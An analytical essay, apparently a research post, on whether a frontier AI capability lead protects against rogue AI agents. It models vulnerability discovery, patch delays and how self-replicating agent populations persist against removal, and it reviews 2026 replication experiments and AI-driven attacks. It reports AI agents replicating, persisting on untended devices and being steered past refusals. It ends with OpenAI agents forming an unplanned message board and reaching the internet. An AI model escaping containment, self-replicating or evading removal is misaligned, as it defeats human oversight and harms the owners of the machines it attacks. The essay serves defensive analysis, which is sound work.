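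WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England, and Britain's National Audit Office estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The affected trusts had not installed the security patch or were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. The health service's IT body had sent warnings in March and April.

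WannaCry had no intelligence. It repeated one attack and couldn't choose targets or change its approach when something went wrong. A British security researcher found what amounted to an off switch and stopped most of the spread within hours. Microsoft and the governments involved were far more capable than the program, but this didn't protect a hospital whose computers still had the flaw. The repair chain stalled twice, first for years while the finder kept the flaw secret, and then for two months at the hospitals.

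The same episode is also good evidence for hardening. One of the world's most capable hacking agencies had built the original tool, yet computers with the March update were immune to it. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the update was free and already available. Windows XP was too old to get the update in March without a special support contract, and Microsoft released a free one for it only after the attack had begun.

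An AI agent would be harder to stop than WannaCry in at least one way, because it could notice that its attack had stopped working and try something else. It would still need machines with flaws it could exploit, and the number of such machines depends on how many flaws attackers and defenders each find.

### What happens if both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to attackers and defenders when both put more effort into a conflict. One of their cases is the search for zero days, which are flaws that attackers know about and the software's developers and users don't. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the attackers' effort and D the defenders' effort (here D is effort, not the capability of a model). One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number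 of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The attackers find A flaws, and the fraction shows how many of these the defenders are likely to have missed. The table gives this number for a system with 100 flaws, including a case in which the defenders search four times as hard, as they might with stronger models and more chips.

| Flaws the attackers find | Zero days if defenders search equally hard | Zero days if defenders search four times as hard |
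|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders put equal effort into searching for flaws, more searching helps the attackers until each side has found half of them, and helps the defenders after that. When both sides have found only a few, they have mostly found different ones, so the defenders don't know about nearly all the flaws the attackers have found. Once the defenders have found almost all of them, the attackers can find few that the defenders don't already know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because an invader can walk round it, but doubling its length closes the gap.

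If this is right, AI tools for finding flaws may be bad for defenders at first and very good for them later. The defenders' lead also looks valuable. If defenders search k times as hard as attackers, the attackers never have more than N/(4k) zero days, and they have none once they have found N/k flaws. A fourfold lead cuts the peak number of zero days from 25 to about 6. But at very low levels of effort, the lead makes almost no difference, as the first row shows.

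### What slow repairs do to the model

The model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defenders find it. That was a reasonable simplification for comparing search efforts, but it hides the steps that currently take the longest. Suppose instead that a victim has installed repairs for only a share r of the flaws that defenders have found. The number of flaws that attackers can use against that victim is then

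min(N, A) × (1 − r × min(N, D) / N).

If both sides eventually find all 100 flaws, the attackers can use 100 × (1 − r) of them. If r is 90%, they can use 10, compared with none in the original model. If r is 12%, the share of Glasswing's reported flaws with a known fix, they can use 88. The result no longer depends on the defenders' advantage, k. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that when an ability is near a performance ceiling, more depends on whether it favours attack or defence.

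When both sides put in equal effort, the tipping point is r = 50%. Below it, more searching by both sides keeps helping attackers until they have found every flaw, and never starts to favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general theory explains why. One condition for their result is that defenders can hold any point they fully cover, but knowing about a flaw doesn't keep attackers out until the defender repairs it. They argue that missile defence fails for a different reason. Some interceptors always miss, and defenders can't deploy enough of them to compensate, so more missiles on both sides means more hits.

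The lead is still useful, because r grows with time. A victim that installs every repair within L months has r close to 100% by the time rogue agents can find the same flaws, but for the slowest victims r may still be very low by then.

The other assumptions have also held up unevenly. The model assumes that the flaws attackers find are uncorrelated with those defenders find. In the 2000s the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so defenders gain little by searching. AI may be changing that. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that correlation favours defenders, since it leaves attackers with fewer flaws that defenders don't know about. But it also makes slow repairs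 more dangerous, because if similar models tend to find the same flaws, a rogue agent is likely to find the ones still waiting for a fix.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But developers release new code every day, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say the long run would clearly favour defenders only if they found most flaws faster than new ones appeared. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If only attackers invest, they gain regardless of what the model predicts when both sides do.

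Attackers can also break in without a zero day, by stealing a password or fooling an employee. Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks for later work.

### Attacks with cheap models in 2026

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that became public in 2026 didn't depend on zero days. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The attackers used agent software intended for authorised security testing, with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers, and a rogue agent could buy access from such resellers too.

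Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate or more. Many of these breaches may have involved AI, but the total doesn't show which methods attackers used, and one breach at a shared supplier can produce many reports.

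SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes a July theft from the government of Taiwan in which up to eight AI agents worked in parallel for about four days. They mapped 21 government systems, took control of 85 employee accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream found the attackers' files and described the campaign as autonomous. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but called it a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. The agents exploited security failures that organisations have known how to prevent for years.

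The software that organised the agents in this case was open-source, but Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that researchers couldn't determine which model it ran on. It might have been a frontier model, so although the theft is often described as an attack with free tools, only the organising software is known to have been free. The theft shows what a small team of agents could do to a government in mid-2026, but not that a cheap model would have been enough.

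Two other cases are better evidence about cheap models, because investigators identified the models used. *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (CybersecAsia, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal whose agent ran on a DeepSeek model, scanned more than 460 targets and broke into at least three organisations. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an espionage group that used mainly DeepSeek models to help steal government documents.

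An attacker can afford a low success rate if each attempt is cheap. Three break-ins from 460 targets is a success rate of about 0.7%. DeepSeek V4-Pro's attempts on AISI's simulated company network cost $1.19 each. At that price, one attempt on each of the 460 targets would have cost about $550, or about $180 per organisation breached, which is less than a human expert would cost for a few hours' work.

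### What the people contributed

People directed all of these attacks, and none of the agents was rogue. In the espionage case, the operator gave the agent instructions from a phone. In Taiwan, people got the models past their initial refusals to help and apparently chose the first targets. Operators also set up the servers and paid for the computing. A rogue agent would have to do all of this itself or find a way to do without it.

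Even so, the attacks are quite informative about the cyber threshold, because the agents did much of the technical work of breaking in. In Taiwan they tried several approaches at once, checked their own findings and threw out seven that were mistaken. They would still have these skills without a human operator, and an agent acting on its own would need them. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's own agents have also reached outside systems without anyone directing an attack, though those agents weren't running on cheap models.

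Choosing targets might be easier for a rogue agent than for a spy. An agent that wants money or a server can attack whichever of 460 targets is easiest to break into, whereas a spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's protection. However, these attacks provide no evidence that an agent can turn stolen files into money by itself.

The cases also show agents being careless. The criminal's agent exposed its own files by mistake, which revealed the operation, and investigators found the espionage group through a server it had left open. A rogue agent that made such mistakes would give defenders an early chance to find it. But investigators catch the careless attackers, so the public record probably makes agents look clumsier than they are.

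### Record repairs and a steady share of exploited flaws

Defenders also fixed many flaws over the same months. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had patched over a thousand flaws in a month. For software with well-funded maintainers, the middle of the repair chain, producing patches, is clearly working.

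Far more security flaws are being discovered, but a typical flaw is no more likely to be used in an attack. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that VulnCheck has tracked, it knows of attacks on two, fewer than the six or so expected at a 1.4% rate.

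However, if the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Martin reports that experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with a constant share unless the additional exploited flaws have had few victims so far. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, since WannaCry would have added very little to it despite the damage it did.

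The strongest evidence that a cyber threshold can move is the NCSC's judgement that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, as reported in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Victims needed to install updates, remove old systems and control who could log in, none of which requires a frontier model.

Organisations have had that advice for decades, and many still haven't followed it. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" and warns that British organisations have left long-standing weaknesses for AI to find. Until recently, many of these organisations were safe because skilled attackers didn't think them worth the effort. Agents that are cheap to run remove that protection, and a stronger model doesn't restore it if only someone else has it.

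### Which targets a frontier lead protects

The table sorts targets by how quickly their machines are protected after a defender discovers a flaw. The delays are rough judgements rather than measurements, and any organisation may do much better or worse than others of its kind.

| Target | How protection arrives | Does a lead of four to seven months protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud service | The company finds flaws in its own systems and repairs them directly | Mostly yes |
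| Phones and browsers with automatic updates | The developer sends the repair to nearly every user within days or weeks | Mostly yes, except just after a release |
| A well-run bank | Staff test and install updates quickly and watch for intruders | Mostly yes, if its suppliers are equally quick |
| Software that depends on small open-source projects | A few maintainers work through a long queue, then other companies update their products | Often no |
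| A hospital or town council with old systems | Staff install updates months late, or can't without interrupting services | Usually no |
| Equipment whose maker no longer supports it | No repair arrives | No |
| An employee's weak password | No software update helps; the organisation has to change how people log in | Only if it does so |

The targets in the upper rows include some of the world's richest and best-known organisations, which is probably why the people who work there find a lead so reassuring. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls the targets towards the bottom "trailing-edge organizations". They gain least from the lead, and some of them provide services that people can't do without for a day.

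Defenders could still protect many of these organisations by doing the work for them. A government could pay to replace a hospital's old systems, or a cloud company could take over running them and install security fixes itself. This would move the hospital up the table without any improvement in frontier AI. But it takes money, staff and often years of planning, so a lead of a few months would be too short if the work started only after the danger appeared.

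Protected targets can also depend on unprotected ones. A bank with excellent security still needs electricity, and it may send its customers' data to a small firm that hasn't updated its software in months. After the theft in Taiwan, the agents scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

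## When a population of agents can persist against removal

When an agent breaks into a machine, the owner may notice, disconnect the machine and wipe it. This eliminates an agent that has no other copies. Here, a population of copies persists if it makes new copies at least as fast as defenders remove old ones. It can persist even if defenders remove every copy they find, provided they find copies rarely enough.

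### Growth and removal

Let c be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and let x be the removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders shut down per day. A population that starts with P(0) copies has, after t days,

P(t) = P(0) × e^((c − x)t).

A population of agents grows if its copying rate, c, is larger than its removal rate, x, and shrinks if x is larger than c. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect agents on cheap household devices to take days to double in number, so three days is a reasonable working figure. With that doubling time, c is ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 new copies per existing copy per day. The removal rate x is one divided by the average number of days a copy lasts.

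| Average time before removal | Removal rate per day | What the population does | 1,000 copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.50 | Halves every 2.6 days | Fewer than one on average |
| 4.3 days | 0.23 | Stays level | About 1,000 |
| 7 days | 0.14 | Doubles about every 8 days | About 14,000 |

At this copying speed, a copy takes 4.3 days to make one replacement, so the population grows only if the average copy lasts longer than that. If defenders take a week on average to shut down each copy, the population can still grow even as they remove thousands.

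These are averages, and a small population can die out by luck. In the seven-day case, if copying and removal happen at random times, a single copy and all its descendants have a 62% chance of dying out, since defenders may find the first copy before it copies itself. A population that starts with ten copies has less than a 1% chance of dying out. Defenders therefore have a much easier job if they react while there are only a few copies than if they react a month later.

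Growth also slows as the agents run out of new machines. If defenders clean machines without repairing the flaw that let the agents in, the agents can return, and in the seven-day case they would end up on about 38% of all vulnerable machines (1 − x/c). If defenders also repair the flaw on each machine they clean, the number of vulnerable machines falls until the agents can no longer replace their losses.

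### Maintained and untended machines

The analysis so far has treated all machines as alike, but some owners watch theirs closely and others have forgotten that they own them. A machine is maintained if somebody installs its updates and would notice an intruder. Otherwise it is untended, like a television box whose maker has gone out of business or a server left running in a cupboard after a project ended.

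Suppose there are a million vulnerable machines, 10% of them untended. Each copy still makes an average of 0.23 new copies per day, which land on machines at random, and the agents can retake a machine after its owner cleans it. The table gives the level at which the population settles.

| Average time before removal | Copies on 900,000 maintained machines | Copies on 100,000 untended machines |
|---|---|---|
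| Maintained: 1 day. Untended: 100 days | About 17,000 | About 66,000 |
| Maintained: 2.4 hours. Untended: 100 days | About 1,200 | About 58,000 |
| Maintained: 1 day. Untended: 30 days | None | None |

In the first row, the agents persist even though the removal rate averaged over all million machines is about 0.9 per day, nearly four times the copying rate. If every machine had that removal rate, the agents should vanish within days. But a copy that lands on an untended machine has 100 days to make others, so the average new copy lasts 10.9 days (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100), long enough to make about 2.5 replacements.

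Cleaning maintained machines ten times faster removes 93% of the copies there but only about 12% of those on untended machines. Reaching the untended machines within 30 days instead of 100 is still slow, but it eliminates the whole population because the average copy then lasts only 3.9 days. Most of the benefit therefore comes from cleaning the untended machines, which are a tenth of the total and the ones the best-equipped defenders have the least access to.

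The assumption that copies land on machines at random probably overstates the agents' ability to persist. Machines powerful enough to run a good model are expensive, and people tend to look after expensive machines. The size of the smallest adequate model therefore matters a great deal for persistence, because a population would find very few untended machines with data-centre chips but millions of untended television boxes.

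### Conficker

The Conficker worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, shows how long the copies that survive a removal effort can last. It began attacking Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for help catching the worm's authors. In February 2009, security companies, researchers and the organisations that run the internet's address system formed a group to fight it. The group took control of the web addresses from which the worm was supposed to fetch its instructions, which largely cut its authors off from the infected machines.

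The machines stayed infected, though.

| Date | Estimated number of infected machines |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9 to 15 million |
| Late 2011 | 1.7 million |
| 2015 | 400,000 to nearly 1 million |
| 2019 | About 500,000 |

These figures come from different counting methods (the 2011 figure covers only machines on which Microsoft's security software found the worm), so only the broad trend is reliable. If the population fell from 9 million to about 1 million in six years, it halved roughly every two years. That is a net decline of about 0.1% a day, compared with 27% a day in the two-day example above. After 2015 it seems to have fallen more slowly, if at all, as one would expect once the careful owners had cleaned their machines.

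In 2015, Hadi Asghari and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied the Conficker clean-up. Several countries had set up national centres to help people remove such infections, but the researchers found no visible effect. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced Windows XP computers. By then Conficker's creators had abandoned it, so Microsoft and most of the security industry were working against a program that no longer changed.

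An AI agent would need far more memory and processing power from each machine than Conficker did. The worm was a small file that ran unnoticed on almost any old computer. A language model needs gigabytes of memory and keeps the processor busy, so an owner may notice that the machine is slow or hot. Many of the half-million computers still infected in 2019 probably couldn't have run a useful model. However, an agent could look for new ways to spread, whereas Conficker was limited to the few built into it.

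### Rats on an island

People who fight invasive species have long faced the same problem. In 1995, the Australian researchers Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien set out the conditions for eradicating a pest. Removal must outpace breeding at every population density, including when few animals remain and each is hard to find. New animals must not arrive from outside. Every animal that can breed must be within reach of the traps or poison.

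Islands sometimes meet these conditions. A conservation team spread poison over all the rat-infested parts of South Georgia, a remote island in the South Atlantic, then searched with dogs for survivors and declared the island free of rats in 2018. Nobody has done anything similar on a continent, where rats always have somewhere else to live outside the treated area.

Rogue agents are harder to remove from the internet than from an AI company's own data centre, because some machines on the internet are in countries whose governments won't cooperate and others belong to people nobody can identify. Preventing new populations is harder still. Even if defenders removed every copy of a rogue agent, anyone could start another population from the same open-weight model, deliberately or by accident. Defenders can't eliminate that source, so the most they can hope for is long periods without rogue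 agents.

The comparison with a forest is too pessimistic in one respect, because electronic devices don't renew themselves. A population of agents confined to one kind of vulnerable television box would shrink as the boxes broke and people threw them away, unless shops kept selling new ones with the same weaknesses.

### What a surviving remnant can do

Surviving and doing harm are separate thresholds. In April 2009, the operators of the Conficker worm used it to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some machines. After they gave up, hundreds of thousands of infected computers kept checking for instructions that were never sent, but the worm itself did very little harm. Infection was still a bad sign, since the Delft researchers found that some of these computers also carried a more dangerous program used for bank theft.

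A remnant of AI agents might be just as harmless. A few thousand copies that each produce a sentence a minute on somebody's television box can't do much beyond wasting electricity. Doing harm also tends to shorten a copy's life, which gives an agent that wants to survive a reason to avoid it. Suppose a copy that lies low lasts seven days and a copy that attacks other people's systems lasts two, because victims complain and investigators trace the attack. If copies double every three days, the population that lies low grows and the one that attacks dies out.

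Defenders can't rely on that restraint. A population could stay quiet while it grew and then attack all at once, doing the damage before defenders could remove it. It could also wait for a better model. Rogue agents reach every fixed threshold that the frontier reaches, after a lag, but only if some of them survive until the new model becomes available. A population that persists for a year can switch to whatever small model is best by then without breaking into its machines again. Its hardware still limits it, because a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory can't hold a large model, even one that circulates freely.

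### From separate skills to working copies

Until recently, it was unclear whether agents could copy themselves at all. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, broke replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining resources and model weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for long periods. The institute concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly.

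The UK AI Security Institute found that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud company's website, but struggled to set up copies on it and keep their access, the steps that decide whether they persist. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 task groups. The test scored each part separately, which made it easier, and the institute did not claim that a model that passed every part could do the whole. Failure rates compound over a long job, so an agent that succeeds at each of six steps 80% of the time finishes all six only 26% of the time.

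In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested both abilities in a single task. An agent had to break into a server through a planted flaw and set up a working model there, with no human help after the first instruction. Besides the small open-weight models whose results appeared earlier, Palisade tested three generations of closed models from each of two companies.

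| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The success rate of Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Each figure is based on 36 runs, which is enough to establish a rise that large. The rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting its refusals as failures lowers its success rate to 15%.

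Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Palisade used an open-weight model because closed models can't access their own weights. When Qwen tried to make the next copy, it succeeded 19% of the time against the same target. A frontier model would therefore be good at starting a population, but the copies it installed would be much worse at making more.

Palisade also tested whether copies could continue the chain. Copies of the Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, against targets with different flaws. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to replace itself. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B moved through rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, making three copies in a row in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At under an hour per attempt, 17 attempts might fit into a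 day. But each of these easy targets also had a data-centre chip that could run the model, and hardly any real network is like that.

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the result posed an immediate threat. They said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would probably look suspicious to anyone monitoring it. That seems right for large models on monitored networks, but the argument is weaker for smaller models, whose compressed weights can fit into about 15 gigabytes, and for networks that nobody monitors.

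### A worm that works out its own attacks

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere ran an agent for much longer, in 15 trials of seven days each with no human direction (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They built an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and household-type devices, with weaknesses that are common in real companies. The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single AI chip. It ran this model on captured machines that had a suitable chip, so it needed no commercial provider and paid nothing for computing.

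| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the agent gained high-level control | 23.1 |
| Machines on which it installed a copy of itself | 20.4 (62% of the network) |
| Longest chain of copies | 5.1 generations |

Going from one copy to about 21 in a week means doubling every 1.6 days. Defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 2.3 days to cancel that growth. This figure is rough because growth must have slowed as the agent ran out of easy machines, and it applies to a network where every machine had a known weakness.

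The agent also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings. It could switch to another weakness on the same machine, so patching one flaw protects fewer machines from it than from a worm like WannaCry.

Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have helped their agent hide, so a real one might be harder to notice. But nobody was looking for their agent, so the experiment provides a copying rate and no information about removal. The same is true of Palisade's experiment, which also measured c with x at zero.

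### Television boxes and smart ovens

Zhou and Freeman asked in October 2026 whether agents could run without data centres. They first had a model with 9 billion parameters try to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Then they linked 15 Android television boxes and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, so none could hold the model alone. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

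At that speed, the group produces only about 34,000 tokens a day, so an agent that needed a million tokens to make its next copy would take a month. The UK institute's tests on a simulated company network allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which these 15 boxes would take about eight years to produce. Unless the group keeps spare copies of each piece, it also stops working when any one box goes offline. If each box has a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, the group has a 14% chance of failing that day and will last about a week.

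A smaller model fits on one device and runs much faster, but it makes more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, more than thirty times the speed of Anthropic's 15 boxes. It also issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. Saxton tested one board for one evening, so this isn't much evidence for the trade-off.

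For the copying test, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, cut them off from the internet and started an agent on one of them. Its task was to find the others and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the full cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, these smaller models' success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations.

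The researchers had left a port open on every device, so the agent could get in without a password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, argued that the experiment involved no hacking, no agency and no self-replication, because Anthropic's own software launched the agents and told them to spread.

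Kurtzer is right that the agents didn't hack anything, and Palisade's and the Toronto group's experiments are better evidence on that. His point about the instructions matters less, since a criminal could give the same ones. He is also mostly right that this wasn't self-replication. The headlines left out that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, much as Opus 4.6 did when it installed somebody else's model. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread in Anthropic's experiment, whereas the replicator the company warns about would run on household devices and have no central point to shut off.

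### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. They call the date a rough estimate. As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer completing the full cycle on such devices, so the forecast has not yet come true.

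The date was plausible when they gave it. GLM-5.2 roughly matches the best closed models of February 2026. Adding Epoch AI's lag of six to twelve months for models that fit on a gaming card gives August 2026 to February 2027. That lag is probably longer for long tasks, so missing the date by several months wouldn't be surprising or show that the trend had stopped.

Meeting the forecast would also be less significant than it sounds. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's experiment, is already under the 30-billion-parameter limit, but it ran on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a television box lacks. A small model that could copy itself would still be limited by the speed of the hardware it landed on, and it would have to get through devices whose owners hadn't left them open to attack.

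But many such devices exist. In 2025 Google sued the people behind BadBox 2.0, a criminal network that Google said had taken over more than ten million cheap Android devices, many of them television boxes. The criminals did not need AI to do this. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as recommending both making it harder for replicators to spread and preparing for a world in which they are "here to stay".

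### Agents inside AI companies

The best evidence about removal comes from METR's assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies in early 2026. Those agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but probably couldn't have made it robust enough to survive a serious effort to find and stop it.

These findings are compatible with the replication experiments. Agents inside a frontier company have better models than a population on television boxes and some of the best hardware, which gives them a high c in the growth model. But the company owns every machine, keeps records of what runs on them and can switch any of them off without permission. Once the company starts looking, x can rise from nearly zero to several removals an hour. A weak agent spread across strangers' devices may therefore outlast a strong one inside a company, even though it copies itself slowly.

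The protection inside a company depends on monitoring, which an agent there might interfere with. METR's assessment also can't establish what the stronger models released since then could do.

### Two studies in conflict

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in a wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which graded 19 studies of eight properties that might help AI systems escape human control. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole ability and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated autonomous replication "Speculative", a lower grade than most of the other properties. Only two studies of it qualified, and one gave weak evidence for the ability while the other gave weak evidence against it.

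The review covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the three replication experiments from 2026, which would probably change the balance of evidence. There is no longer much conflict over whether a model can copy itself to another machine under favourable conditions, because several can. The reviewers' complaint about realism still applies in full. No study they graded did well on it, and they suspect that for the most dangerous abilities none responsibly could, because a realistic test of replication would mean releasing an agent onto other people's computers. These experiments are safe to run because they use planted flaws and open ports and have no defenders.

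The removal rate is the least studied number in this subject. Researchers have reported, to the nearest percentage point, how often agents succeed in copying themselves, but estimates of how long a copy would last on a real network still have to rely on data from ordinary malware like Conficker.

### What better AI does to the removal rate

Removing a copy takes several steps, and better AI speeds up only some of them. Somebody has to notice the copy, find out whose machine it is on, get the owner to act, and clean the machine. The times below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Suppose better AI makes noticing and tracing ten times faster.

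| Step | Company server | Company server, better AI | Household device | Household device, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the copy | 20 days | 2 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| Identify the owner | 0 | 0 | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Get the owner to act | 0 | 0 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Clean the machine | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 21 days | 3 days | 86 days | 63.5 days |

If copies double every three days, the break-even removal time is 4.3 days. The improvement cuts removal time on company servers from well above that to below it, so a population confined to them would die out instead of growing. On household devices, the same improvement cuts removal time by about three weeks, but the population would still grow.

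A capability lead can also lower c, the copying rate. If defenders find and repair flaws before rogue agents can use them, each copy has fewer devices to spread to, and defenders have more time to remove it. At a doubling time of 30 days instead of three, the break-even time rises from 4.3 days to 43. Better AI could do this for any device whose maker still sends updates, but repairs won't reach devices that no longer receive them.

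Defenders could enter the machines themselves instead of waiting for owners to act, which is often technically possible but usually illegal without a court's approval. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program linked to the Chinese government, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The first warrant was issued in August 2024 and the last expired in January 2025. The operation depended on a self-delete command built into PlugX, which a rogue agent is unlikely to have. The American warrants also didn't cover infected machines in other countries, so other governments had to run their own operations.

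Governments could speed up removal without any advance in AI. They could prepare warrants and agreements with other countries before a population of agents appears, or require internet providers to disconnect infected customers until somebody cleans their devices. Disconnection could cut off a medical alarm or stop somebody from working. A false positive from a detection system would also disconnect households whose devices weren't infected, so more accurate AI would make it easier to justify acting quickly.

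From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of connected devices to provide security updates for as long as a device is expected to be in use, in most cases at least five years. That should reduce the number of untended devices in the 2030s, but it won't update the television boxes that people have already plugged in.

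## Does a lasting lead protect? The argument premise by premise

Someone can accept that hospitals update late and that nobody cleans old television boxes, and still believe that better AI will protect people well enough. The case for that belief has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The strongest AI models are on the defenders' side.
2. Defenders use those models in the places where rogue agents could do harm.
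3. This use raises danger thresholds, or removes rogue agents, faster than cheap models improve.
4. The harm that still gets through is tolerable.

Therefore, a lasting capability lead protects people from rogue agents.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, they would all be true only 41% of the time. The premises aren't independent, though, since a government that gets good AI into its hospitals will probably also speed up their repairs. The argument can also hold for some kinds of harm but not others.

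### Whose side the strongest models are on

Defenders can get any model that a rogue agent can download or buy, so the first premise usually holds on the open internet. Competition is another reason to want careful developers in the lead. Some developers will take more risks than others, and the careful ones can contain the results only if their own AI is strong enough. If all the careful developers stopped, less careful ones would have the strongest models.

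But careful developers have to keep control of their own models while they hurry to stay ahead, and a model helps defenders only as long as it does what they want. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that some of their strongest models had attacked other organisations during tests. These were frontier models, so defenders had no capability lead over them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began in training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet but needed internet access to get the files. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had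 planned. By 26 May, some of the agents had reached the internet.

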